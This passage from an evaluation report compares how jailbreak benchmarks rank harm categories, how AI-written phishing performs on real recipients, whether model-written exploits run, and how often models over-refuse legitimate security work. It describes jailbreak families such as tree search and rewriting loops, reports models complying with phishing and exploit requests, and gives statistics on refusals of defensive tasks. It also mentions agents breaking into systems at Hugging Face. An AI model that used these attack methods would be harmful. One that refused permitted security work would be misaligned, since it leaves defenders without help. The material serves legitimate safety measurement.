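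The models in that comparison are now old. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected newer HarmBench scores in November 2025. On a scale where 1 is safest, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok-4 0.40. The safest models have too few failures for a ranking of the categories. A model that fails on 2% of HarmBench's 400 text objectives, for example, has only eight failures across seven categories.

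A scoring rule can also determine a category's result in advance. The data company Scale AI ranked models on its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, retired in January 2025, only by how many "high harm" responses they gave to 1,000 prompts. Its definitions had no high-harm level for misinformation and placed phishing emails at the lower level, so a model could have written every phishing email and conspiracy article requested without lowering its rank.

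### Two Anthropic models in ten categories

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study at AI4I, gives one of the most detailed breakdowns for recent models in its June 2026 version. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the same 7,826 objectives and counted a success only when at least two of the three judges voted for it.

Franco used four families of attack:

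- **Tree search:** A second model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest for up to three rounds.
- **Rewriting loop:** A second model reads each refusal and revises the request.
- **Persuasion:** The attacker rewords the request once, using techniques such as appeals to authority, and doesn't react to the reply.
- **Fixed disguises:** A program applies six standard transformations, such as encoding the text, and makes one attempt with each.

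Tree search had the highest overall success rate against both models. The table gives its rate in each category, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 27.6% (206) | 13.7% (102) |
| Criminal and economic | 14.7% (150) | 3.2% (33) |
| Content and cultural | 13.2% (71) | 6.9% (37) |
| Ethical and social | 11.7% (116) | 10.2% (101) |
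| Cybersecurity | 11.4% (83) | 0.4% (3) |
| Physical safety | 9.7% (85) | 4.4% (39) |
| Information and political | 9.0% (48) | 7.3% (39) |
| Privacy and data | 7.5% (38) | 2.0% (10) |
| Decisions and advice | 6.0% (95) | 6.6% (105) |
| Intellectual property | 3.0% (9) | 2.6% (8) |
| All objectives | 11.5% (901) | 6.1% (477) |

The stricter five-judge panel that Franco used later lowered the overall rates to 8.5% and 5.0%.

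Child safety was the weakest category for both models, by a wide margin for Opus 4.8. The other categories ranked much less consistently across the two models. Cybersecurity was in the middle for Opus 4.8 but was Fable 5's best category. The information and political category, which includes misinformation, was seventh-worst for Opus 4.8 and third-worst for Fable 5. Across all ten categories, the two orders have a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order. A correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in five.

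Some of the smaller gaps in the table mean little. Opus 4.8's rates for privacy (7.5%) and for information and political requests (9.0%) differ by 1.5 points, and each is based on about 500 objectives. Even if those objectives were independent random samples, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's gap between the same two categories is 5.3 points, which is too large for chance to explain.

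The 0.4% success rate against Fable 5 for cybersecurity may partly reflect a filter in front of the model, since many of the tree-search attempts got no response.

The order of categories also depends on the attack. The rewriting loop succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 16.6% of cybersecurity objectives, its highest rate in the eight categories where Franco tried it, while tree search succeeded on 11.4%. On criminal and economic objectives, the loop succeeded on 5.6% and tree search on 14.7%. An evaluator who used only the loop would have told Anthropic to work on cybersecurity first, although four other categories had higher success rates under tree search.

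### How pooling hides a weak category

Franco also pooled all four attack families into one robustness figure per category, which is 100% minus the share of all attempts that succeeded. Opus 4.8 scored about 96% on this measure in both cybersecurity and child safety, but the strongest attack broke 11.4% of the cybersecurity objectives and 27.6% of the child safety ones.

The counts for each attack explain how this happened. The totals of attempts are approximate, because they are worked out from the published percentages.

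| Attack on Opus 4.8 | Attempts per objective | Cybersecurity | Child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1 | 11.4% (83) | 27.6% (206) |
| Rewriting loop | 1 | 16.6% (120) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 1 | 6.3% (46) | 3.6% (27) |
| Fixed disguises | 6 | 0.5% (20) | 0.4% (19) |
| All attempts | 9 or 8 | 4.1% (269 of about 6,500) | 4.2% (252 of about 6,000) |

Both figures are low mainly because the fixed disguises almost never work but make up six of the nine attempts on each cybersecurity objective and six of the eight on each child safety objective. An attack that succeeds on more than a quarter of the objectives in a category therefore has little effect on the total.

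The pooled success rates for cybersecurity and child safety look alike because Franco did not run the rewriting loop on child safety. The loop produced 120 of the 269 cybersecurity successes. For the three attacks that Franco ran on both categories alone, the pooled rate falls to about 2.6% for cybersecurity and stays at 4.2% for child safety. If Franco had also run the loop on child safety, and it had worked as well there as tree search did, the pooled rate for child safety would have been about 6.8%.

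Giving each attack family equal weight removes the dilution, but the two categories still cover different attacks. The average success rate is then 8.7% for cybersecurity, over four attacks, and 10.5% for child safety, over three. On the three attacks they share, the average is 6.1% for cybersecurity and 10.5% for child safety. A fair comparison has to use the same attacks in both categories, however they are weighted.

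The subcategory results have the same problem. Franco published them only in pooled form, with these as the highest:

| Model | Subcategory | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Phishing or ransomware | 11.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Exploit development | 8.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Public-order disruption | 7.4% |
| Fable 5 | Misinformation or disinformation | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | Insulting or harassing speech | 5.8% |
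| Fable 5 | Public-order disruption | 4.2% |
| Fable 5 | Market manipulation | 4.2% |

Phishing or ransomware had a pooled success rate of 11.5%. With about nine attempts per objective, that amounts to roughly one success for every objective in the subcategory. This is a far worse result than Opus 4.8's overall rate under tree search, although that rate is also 11.5%. If the fixed disguises worked as rarely on phishing or ransomware as in the rest of cybersecurity, the three other attacks must have succeeded about a third of the time on average. Malware generation, also in the cybersecurity category, had a pooled rate of 1.0%.

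Tree search must account for nearly all of the successes behind Fable 5's pooled misinformation rate of 5.8%. A software fault stopped the rewriting loop's tests on this model before they reached the information and political category, where persuasion never succeeded and the disguises succeeded four times. Tree search made only one of the eight attempts on each objective, so it must have broken between about a third and a half of the misinformation objectives to produce that pooled rate. Yet its rate for the whole information and political category was 7.3%.

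The equal success rates for misinformation and insulting speech are also a coincidence of which attacks were run on each. The loop added another strong attack against Fable 5 on insulting speech, but it did not run on misinformation. If it had, the two rates would probably have differed.

### FORTRESS and its three domains

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer kinds of harm but many more models. It tested 26 models released between May 2024 and spring 2025 on 500 single-turn attack prompts written by people at Scale AI. The prompts cover three domains: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; political violence and terrorism; and criminal and financial activities.

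Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three judge models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The response's score is the percentage of questions answered yes, and the tested model's risk score is the average over all prompts. A risk score of 40 means that, on average, 40% of the questions about a response were answered yes, not that 40% of attacks succeeded.

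The last row of the table below averages the published scores of all 26 models.

| Model | Political violence | Crime and finance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.2 | 43.9 | 15.1 |
| o3 | 17.0 | 20.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 59.0 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2 | 39.8 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Average of 26 models | 39.8 | 45.4 | 41.0 |

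The averages are within six points of each other, much like HarmBench's, but Claude Opus 4's scores range from 15 to 44. Crime and finance was the worst domain for 17 of the 26 models, including all seven from Anthropic. Weapons was the worst for eight, including all four from Meta.

The small difference between the averages may come from the prompts. Their writers kept trying until they found one that worked on a model, and nothing ensured that the crime and weapons prompts ended up equally hard for models to resist. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain why Claude Opus 4 did 29 points worse on crime than on weapons while Llama 4 Maverick did five points better, because both models received the same prompts and should both have done worse on the harder set. The writers did develop each prompt against a particular company's model, which could favour or hurt some models in some domains,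 but they spread this work almost evenly over the main developers.

The judges are also an unlikely explanation. Knight and colleagues found that the judges agreed with people 90.4% of the time on political violence, 88.6% on crime and 88.4% on weapons. These figures are averages over models, so a judge could still have treated one model's crime answers unusually harshly.

Some models were also generally less cautious about crime than about weapons. FORTRESS pairs each attack prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 12.8% of the harmless crime requests, compared with 27.8% of the harmless weapons requests, and its risk score was higher for crime.

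FORTRESS provides little evidence on malware because Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking, which they found hard to score objectively. Phishing appears in a "privacy/scams" group of 30 prompts, along with data leaks and attacks on AI training data. Some groups are even smaller, and o3's very low score for illegal weapons, 3.57, is based on nine prompts.

Newer models have much lower overall risk scores on the benchmark. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which uses about 1,010 prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6, compared with 61.7 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt that a provider's filter blocks counts as zero, so these scores reflect the filters as well as the models. The leaderboard does not break scores down by domain, so it does not show whether Claude Fable 5.2 has the same weakness on financial crime that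 Claude Opus 4 had.

### The resilience gap

To separate requests that a model would have answered anyway from refusals that a jailbreak overcame, Goel and colleagues calculate the resilience gap for each category:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without an attack − safe-response rate under attack

A model that gives safe answers to 85% of plain requests and 64% of the same requests under attack has a gap of 21 percentage points. The first rate measures how safely the model handles plain requests, and the gap measures how much attacks weaken its refusals.

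MLCommons' October 2025 draft release gives results for 12 hazards, averaged over 39 unnamed open-weight models. It applied every jailbreak technique to each of 1,200 plain requests. This avoids the problem with Franco's pooled rates, because every category was tested with the same attacks. Weak techniques still lower the overall effect, but they do so for every hazard.

| Hazard | Safe without attack | Safe under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
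|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Intellectual property | 88.1% | 65.9% | 22.3 |
| Privacy | 85.2% | 63.8% | 21.3 |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.3% | 60.0% | 22.3 |
| Defamation | 81.8% | 58.5% | 23.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| All 12 hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

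Under attack, the models had nearly the same safe-response rates for defamation (58.5%) and self-harm (58.7%). But they gave unsafe answers to 26% of the plain self-harm requests and only 18% of the plain defamation requests. A developer could improve the self-harm result considerably by teaching the model to handle plain requests better, while improving the defamation result depends more on resisting jailbreaks.

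Sexual content has the smallest gap between results on plain requests and results under jailbreaks, but the worst results under jailbreaks. The models already gave responses rated unsafe to about four in ten plain requests, so jailbreaks had less room to raise the rate. Ranking hazards by the gap alone would therefore make sexual content look the most resilient. Hate has the best results on plain requests and the largest gap.

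The order of the categories changes again when the drop is measured as a share of the safe responses each category had before jailbreaking. Jailbreaks removed 25.7 of the 88.9 points for hate, or 29% of its safe responses. The share was slightly larger for weapons, though also about 29%, and 11% for sexual content. Both measures are valid, but measuring the drop in points favours categories that had fewer safe responses to begin with.

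For 11 of the 12 hazards, the gap was within six points of the overall figure, and Goel and colleagues conclude that no small group of hazards caused the drop. The attacks also narrowed the difference between the hazards with the best and worst safe-response rates, from almost 30 points to 13. Since these are averages over 39 models, individual models may well have differed more, as they did in HarmBench and FORTRESS.

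The gap is also a net figure, because jailbreaks turned some safe responses unsafe and some unsafe responses safe. If a jailbreak turns 20 of 100 responses from safe to unsafe and another 20 from unsafe to safe, the gap is zero, even though the attacker has gained 20 unsafe answers.

The judge is the weakest part of these results. On a set of labelled responses to jailbreaks, it missed 17.1% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on responses to plain requests, because it flagged only 20.1% of them, and at the labelled set's rate it should have flagged at least 29.7% even if every response were safe. If jailbreaks produce odd-looking responses that trigger false alarms, some of the 19.8-point gap comes from the judge, perhaps more in some categories than in others.

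In February, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, but published no new scores. They explained that nobody had yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, so a failure might reflect the judge's errors on that type of attack. MLCommons (2026) said this was "not a Benchmark release".

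In version 1.0, which followed in October 2026, the overall resilience gap was about 7.6 points, down from 19.8. The drop doesn't show that models became more resilient, because the models and the set of requests had changed.

### Orders that recur and orders that reverse

These studies agree most on intellectual property. It had the lowest attack success rate in HarmBench and for Opus 4.8 under tree search, and the highest safe-response rate under attack in the MLCommons draft. But some of this agreement comes from how the studies scored responses. HarmBench's result comes from its demanding copyright rule, and Franco's judges had to find a response genuinely harmful, a standard that a copied chapter or a borrowed logo may not meet.

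Models also resist privacy violations fairly well in tests that give privacy its own category. Tree search had its third-lowest success rate on privacy for Opus 4.8 and its second-lowest for Fable 5. In the MLCommons draft, privacy had the third-highest safe-response rate both with and without jailbreaks. The two projects used different models, requests and judges, which makes their agreement more convincing. HarmBench and FORTRESS don't provide a further check because both group privacy with other harms.

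Weapons do not rank consistently against other harm categories. In FORTRESS, they were the safest domain for Claude Opus 4 and the riskiest for every Llama model. In the MLCommons draft, they had the third-lowest safe-response rate under attack. Some developers protect this domain more heavily than others, which could explain the variation.

Success rates differed much more between categories in Cisco's conversations than in any of the averages above, partly because Conley and Chang tried harder in some categories than in others.

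The reversal is sharpest in computer security, and it is not limited to the two Anthropic models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also collected scores for eight models on AIR-Bench's four broadest groups of risk, where 1 is again the safest score. The system and operational group includes hacking, along with automated decisions and advice in regulated professions.

| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
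|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The system and operational group had the lowest average score of any group, at 0.56 across the eight models. It was the weakest group for seven of them but the strongest for GPT-5, so the average is a poor guide to where GPT-5 needs work. The group also covers very different harms, so a low score could come from a model that writes malware or from one that gives legal advice too freely.

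## Phishing and malware requests

Almost any current assistant can write a convincing phishing email, so a phishing test mostly measures whether the assistant is willing to write one. Malware is harder to write, and an assistant that agrees to a request may still produce code that doesn't work. Evaluators can check the code by running it, but the only comparable test of a phishing email is to send it to someone and see whether it deceives them.

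### What evaluators ask for in phishing tests

The simplest phishing request is for a generic email that a criminal could send unchanged to thousands of people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, using details such as their employer or a recent project. A whole campaign also involves finding and researching targets, sending the emails and recording who clicks. JailbreakBench's phishing objective is only to write an email, which a judge can grade by reading it.

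Each task involved in phishing also has a legitimate use. Banks send reminders, recruiters research strangers before writing to them, and marketing departments track clicks. Many organisations also send fake phishing emails to train their own staff, and those need to be about as convincing as a criminal's. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. Most models they tested refused when a request used the word "phishing" and complied when it didn't, and the models never refused to research the targets.

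Their own results suggest the argument is slightly overstated. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But Claude could see the sender's address, which an assistant asked to write an email can't see. The true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 18%, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails.

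Evaluators can state or hide the malicious purpose of a phishing request, but both approaches are imperfect. If they state it, the model may be reacting to that statement, which a real criminal would leave out. If they hide it, a model that complies may be behaving as its developer intended.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested six assistants with 40 requests for messages aimed at older people. Ten were open requests for phishing, ten gave research as an excuse, ten left out any criminal purpose, and ten claimed that the safety filters were off. A judge model counted a reply as a success if it contained phishing content, even with a disclaimer.

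GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each complied with at least seven of the ten requests in at least one of the four groups. With only ten requests per group, a score of seven is consistent with a true compliance rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Some requests left out the criminal purpose and could have come from honest users, so complying with them isn't always a failure. All six models now have successors.

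### AI-written phishing sent to people

A judge can tell whether an assistant wrote a phishing email, but not whether the email would fool anyone. A few research teams have tested this by sending AI-written phishing emails to people and counting clicks.

Fred Heiding, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, has worked on several of these studies. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which had 112 participants, 30–44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules. The gap had closed by the time of Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people around universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails, and split them into four groups:

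| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

GPT-4o researched each person online, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The fully automated process cost about four cents per email, while doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per person.

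The AI's emails and the experts' email both had a 54% click rate, but this doesn't show that the AI was as good as the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. The gap between the control email and the other three is too large to be chance, although the control was a weak comparison because the researchers adapted it from ordinary spam.

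In their 2025 study, Heiding and Lermen also sent emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. The researchers sent 268 emails in total, so the click rate per email was about 4.5%.

| Company or assistant behind the email | Emails sent | Successful emails |
|---|---|---|
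| Meta | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

These counts are too small to rank the assistants by how persuasive they are. With a true click rate of 9%, about the same as for Meta's emails, 33 emails would get no clicks about one time in twenty. The table does show that GPT and Claude, which complied least in the other half of the study, still wrote phishing emails that the researchers could use. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective.

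*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. The employees hadn't volunteered, but the university told them a week beforehand that training was coming.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
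|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the tailored AI emails, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring emails with AI almost tripled the click rate. Part of that increase comes from comparing different people, because only employees with information about them online could get a tailored email, while most generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have information online, and roughly 6% clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

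The human author did much better than the AI, with about seven minutes per target and the same information. This is consistent with Heiding's 54% for both, because Czybik and colleagues wrote the tailored emails with open-weight models run on their own computers. They chose this set-up because a careful criminal might do the same, and it kept the cost to about three cents per email. It also meant that the attacker didn't have to get past any company's safeguards to generate the tailored emails.

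Click rates from different studies are weak evidence of AI's effect unless each study has its own control group. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), employees clicked on 12.47% of simulated phishing emails sent between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. That is higher than the rate for AI-tailored emails at the German university. The difference could come from the staff, the training, the subject of the email or the time of year.

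After clicking, a person must also enter a password before an attacker can steal it. The same employees did so in only 2.99% of the cases where a simulated email led to a login page. The AI studies didn't measure this step, because they sent anyone who clicked to a survey or a training page. Czybik and colleagues also had their server put on the spam filter's approved list, which a criminal couldn't do.

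Surveys measure harm even less directly. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people gave AI-written emails an average realism rating of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for an existing collection of phishing emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people said they were more likely to click on the most personalised messages, but wrong or inappropriate details made them suspicious. The participants in that study knew the messages were phishing, and according to the paper, its results don't estimate real clicking.

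### Explaining, writing, adapting and running code

Malware requests vary in how much work they leave to the user. Someone who asks how ransomware spreads still has to write the program. Someone who asks for the program still has to make it work on a particular target, and may ask the assistant to adapt it. An AI agent with access to a computer can also run the code, which leaves the user with very little to do.

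Security workers need help with phishing and malware to do their jobs. Teachers explain how attacks work, analysts take malware apart, and penetration testers attack their clients' systems with permission to find weak points.

Many tests mix requests for malicious code with requests for knowledge about it. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) combined eight sets of prompts about malicious code and had five language models sort all 6,675 prompts. The models classified 4,748 as requests for code that would run and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, such as an explanation of a technique. Four of the eight sets were more than 99% code requests, while others were mixed.

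This can distort comparisons between refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 90% of knowledge requests and 50% of code requests. It would refuse about 62% of the combined collection but about 50% of a set containing only code requests. A reader might conclude that the second set was harder to refuse, when the rates differ only because the sets contain different proportions of knowledge and code requests.

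There is some evidence that models refuse explanations more often than code, as the example assumes. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), Young and Moody mention unpublished tests they ran on 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information in words, but their refusal rates for matching code requests were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower. If the result holds up, these models were stricter about explanations, which seems backwards because a criminal would still have to write the code. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) warns that blocking explanations along with code could harm education, research and defence.

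### Testing whether the code works

HarmBench counts a keylogger as a success even if it doesn't run, so its malware results measure a model's willingness to write malware. But a keylogger that doesn't work is of little use to someone who can't program.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, ran the code. They collected 430 known security flaws and gave ten models three separate jobs for each one, making 1,290 requests:

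- **Analysis:** find the flaw in the software and explain it.
- **Proof of concept:** write a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.
- **Exploit:** use the flaw to do something harmful, such as taking control of the program or reading private data.

An exploit gets an attacker into a system, and malware such as ransomware then does the damage. But both have to run to be useful, so the same distinction between trying and succeeding applies.

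The model's code counted as working only if it succeeded against a vulnerable copy of the software and failed against a repaired copy. In many tests, the evaluators also hid a random secret in the software that the code had to retrieve. These checks rule out code that only looks right and code that crashes the program for an unrelated reason. They take a lot of work to set up, and Saebo and colleagues could check only 401 of the 1,290 jobs automatically.

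Three models with open weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests, but on the risky requests that the researchers could check, between 59% and 64% of their attempts worked. Counting every serious attempt as a success would have put the figure close to 100%.

Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. In 12 cases, a filter or the model ended a job with a refusal after the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files.

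Proofs of concept are the hardest to classify as safe or risky. Some only crash a program, while others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that left an attacker less work to do, and the researchers counted 1 and 2 as safe. In about 18% of pairwise comparisons, the experts disagreed on whether a proof of concept was safe.

To check the scores, the researchers measured uplift directly by asking two models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from. For flaws with the highest score, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 of 27 without it to 26 with it, and MiMo's rose from 21 to 26.

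### Refusals of legitimate security requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. CyberSecEval, a series of security tests from Meta, mostly measures compliance with openly malicious requests, but its second version added a "false refusal rate" for harmless ones. CyberDualEval measures both harmful compliance and over-refusal on related tasks, using requests without jailbreaks.

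| Model | Safer proofs of concept refused | Riskier proofs of concept refused | Working results on risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

None of the models was good at telling safer requests from riskier ones. Opus 4.8 refused the safer proofs of concept more often than the riskier ones. A rule that allowed every analysis request and refused everything else, without assessing the risk of each request, would have complied with 73.3% of the safe requests and refused all the risky ones. No model beat that rule on Saebo and colleagues' combined measure of correct compliance and correct refusal. GPT-6 Astra came closest, complying with 72.4% of the safe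 requests.

Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the safe requests and refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. When it did help, its work passed the checks 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. A security team would get better help from the newer model, but much less often.

The companies' filters caused 99.5% of the refusals recorded for the closed models, so the results give little evidence of how the models themselves would have responded. Nearly all of the refusals for Opus 5.5 came from the filter passing requests to the older Opus 5. The researchers stopped the test at that point and counted a refusal, although Opus 5 might still have answered a real user. The 37.6% may therefore understate how much help a security worker would get. The researchers also ran each model only once.

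Over-refusal can hinder defenders in an emergency. Saebo and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Leading closed models refused to help with some of the defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight ones.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 conversations with AI models from a competition where students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models, which date from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about reading logs. These figures count vague answers as refusals.

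Students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than other students (11.6%). When the researchers removed the statements about permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves probably caused some of the refusals. The students who mentioned permission may also have been asking for more sensitive things.

Newer models differ in how they react to such statements. Saebo and colleagues added four explanations, such as a university assignment or a penetration test for a client, to 50 of their tasks. Opus 5.5 then complied with between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused between 20.8% and 50.6% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. Three other models hardly changed.

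These explanations are unreliable because a criminal can type the same words. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) holds that permission cannot be reliably verified, and looks instead at where the agent is working. The paper tested agents in settings such as hospitals and power grids, where it argues they should always refuse to help with an attack. Whether the agents refused depended almost entirely on how the user worded the request, and hardly at all on the setting.

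### Comparing phishing and malware success rates

Suppose an assistant complies with 20% of phishing requests and 20% of malware requests. Nearly all the phishing emails would be usable, because current models can easily write a plausible email. If only 60% of the malware worked, about the rate for the open-weight models' exploits, 12% of malware requests would produce a working program. That is the better figure for a user who can't repair broken code. For an experienced programmer, the true figure is between 12% and 20%, because a nearly finished program can save a lot of work.

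Equal rates can also hide differences in how the evaluators worded the requests. A criminal can ask for a phishing email without mentioning deception, and the result may look like ordinary correspondence. Someone who wants a program that secretly records passwords will find it harder to ask without describing what it does. This may partly explain why Opus 4.8 had a pooled success rate of 11.5% for phishing or ransomware and 1.0% for malware generation in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the 11.5% figure includes some malware.

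Evaluators can also test whether malware works much more easily than whether a phishing email does. A computer can run thousands of programs against copies of the same target and give each a clear pass or fail, although the results may not hold on a network with antivirus software and people monitoring it. Testing phishing emails requires human recipients, whose click rates depend on who they are and what they expect. Evaluators can't recruit a hundred people for each of a thousand emails, so human studies can only check a few examples.

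A low success rate for misuse requests protects people less when a criminal needs the assistant to comply only once. Generic phishing takes only one good email, and at a few cents per message the criminal can afford to have almost everyone ignore it. Refusals matter more in a tailored campaign, which needs a new email for every target and so gives the assistant many chances to refuse. Malware is closer to generic phishing, since one working program can infect many computers and a single success after many refusals may be enough. Criminals refused by closed assistants can also use open-weight models, which produced both the AI-tailored emails in the German study and most of the working exploits in CyberDualEval.

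## Misinformation and privacy requests

Misinformation and privacy violations are harder to recognise than malware because the harm depends on things outside the response. Testers can check whether malware runs, and a judge can usually tell from the code what it is for. But an article saying that a bank has collapsed is misinformation only if the bank is still open, and a paragraph containing someone's home address could help either a courier or a stalker.

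### What counts as a misinformation request

A misinformation category usually covers several kinds of request. The simplest is for a false claim presented as true, such as an article stating that sunscreen causes cancer. Another is for persuasive material in bulk, such as 200 comments in the voices of different voters. Each comment may be mild, and some may be accurate, so the harm comes from the volume and from the pretence that 200 people wrote them. As an example of volume, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

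A user can also ask the assistant to impersonate a source, such as by writing a fake press release from a health agency. The release would deceive readers about who wrote it even if every statement in it were true. Ma and colleagues' misinformation score excludes impersonation, which they list under harassment, and election interference, which they list under politics.

An assistant can also state a falsehood that nobody asked for, which is an error rather than misuse because the user wanted the truth. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) excludes such errors from its test of fake news. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) calls deliberate falsehoods disinformation and inadvertent ones misinformation, and attributes the intent to the person exploiting the assistant.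 By these definitions, the misinformation category in a misuse test mostly covers disinformation.

When someone other than the user has written an assistant's standing instructions, whether a false answer counts as error or misuse depends on whose intent is considered. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, instructed five models, all now old, to answer health questions incorrectly in a confident, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. The answers were disinformation in 88 of 100 cases, including all 20 from each of four models and 8 of 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user of such a chatbot would be asking an honest question, and whoever set it up would be misusing the model. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), a researcher said the partial resistance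 proved that effective safeguards are possible.

An assistant can help with misinformation without writing anything false. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), people playing disinformers asked a chatbot for counterarguments, and one participant had it fact-check false claims before sharing them, to reduce the risk of detection. An assistant that refused to check facts would be of little use to honest users.

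### Parody, fiction and disputed facts

When asked for fake news, a model may write an obvious joke, and judges disagree about whether that counts as a success. Wan and colleagues give the example of a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, followed by a note that the story is false. The response is harmless as written, but someone could post the headline without the note.

Fiction and debate exercises raise the same difficulty. A novelist may need a character who is certain that vaccines cause autism, and a debate coach may need a speech that argues only one side. Both requests are ordinary, but anyone could copy the text and post it as sincere.

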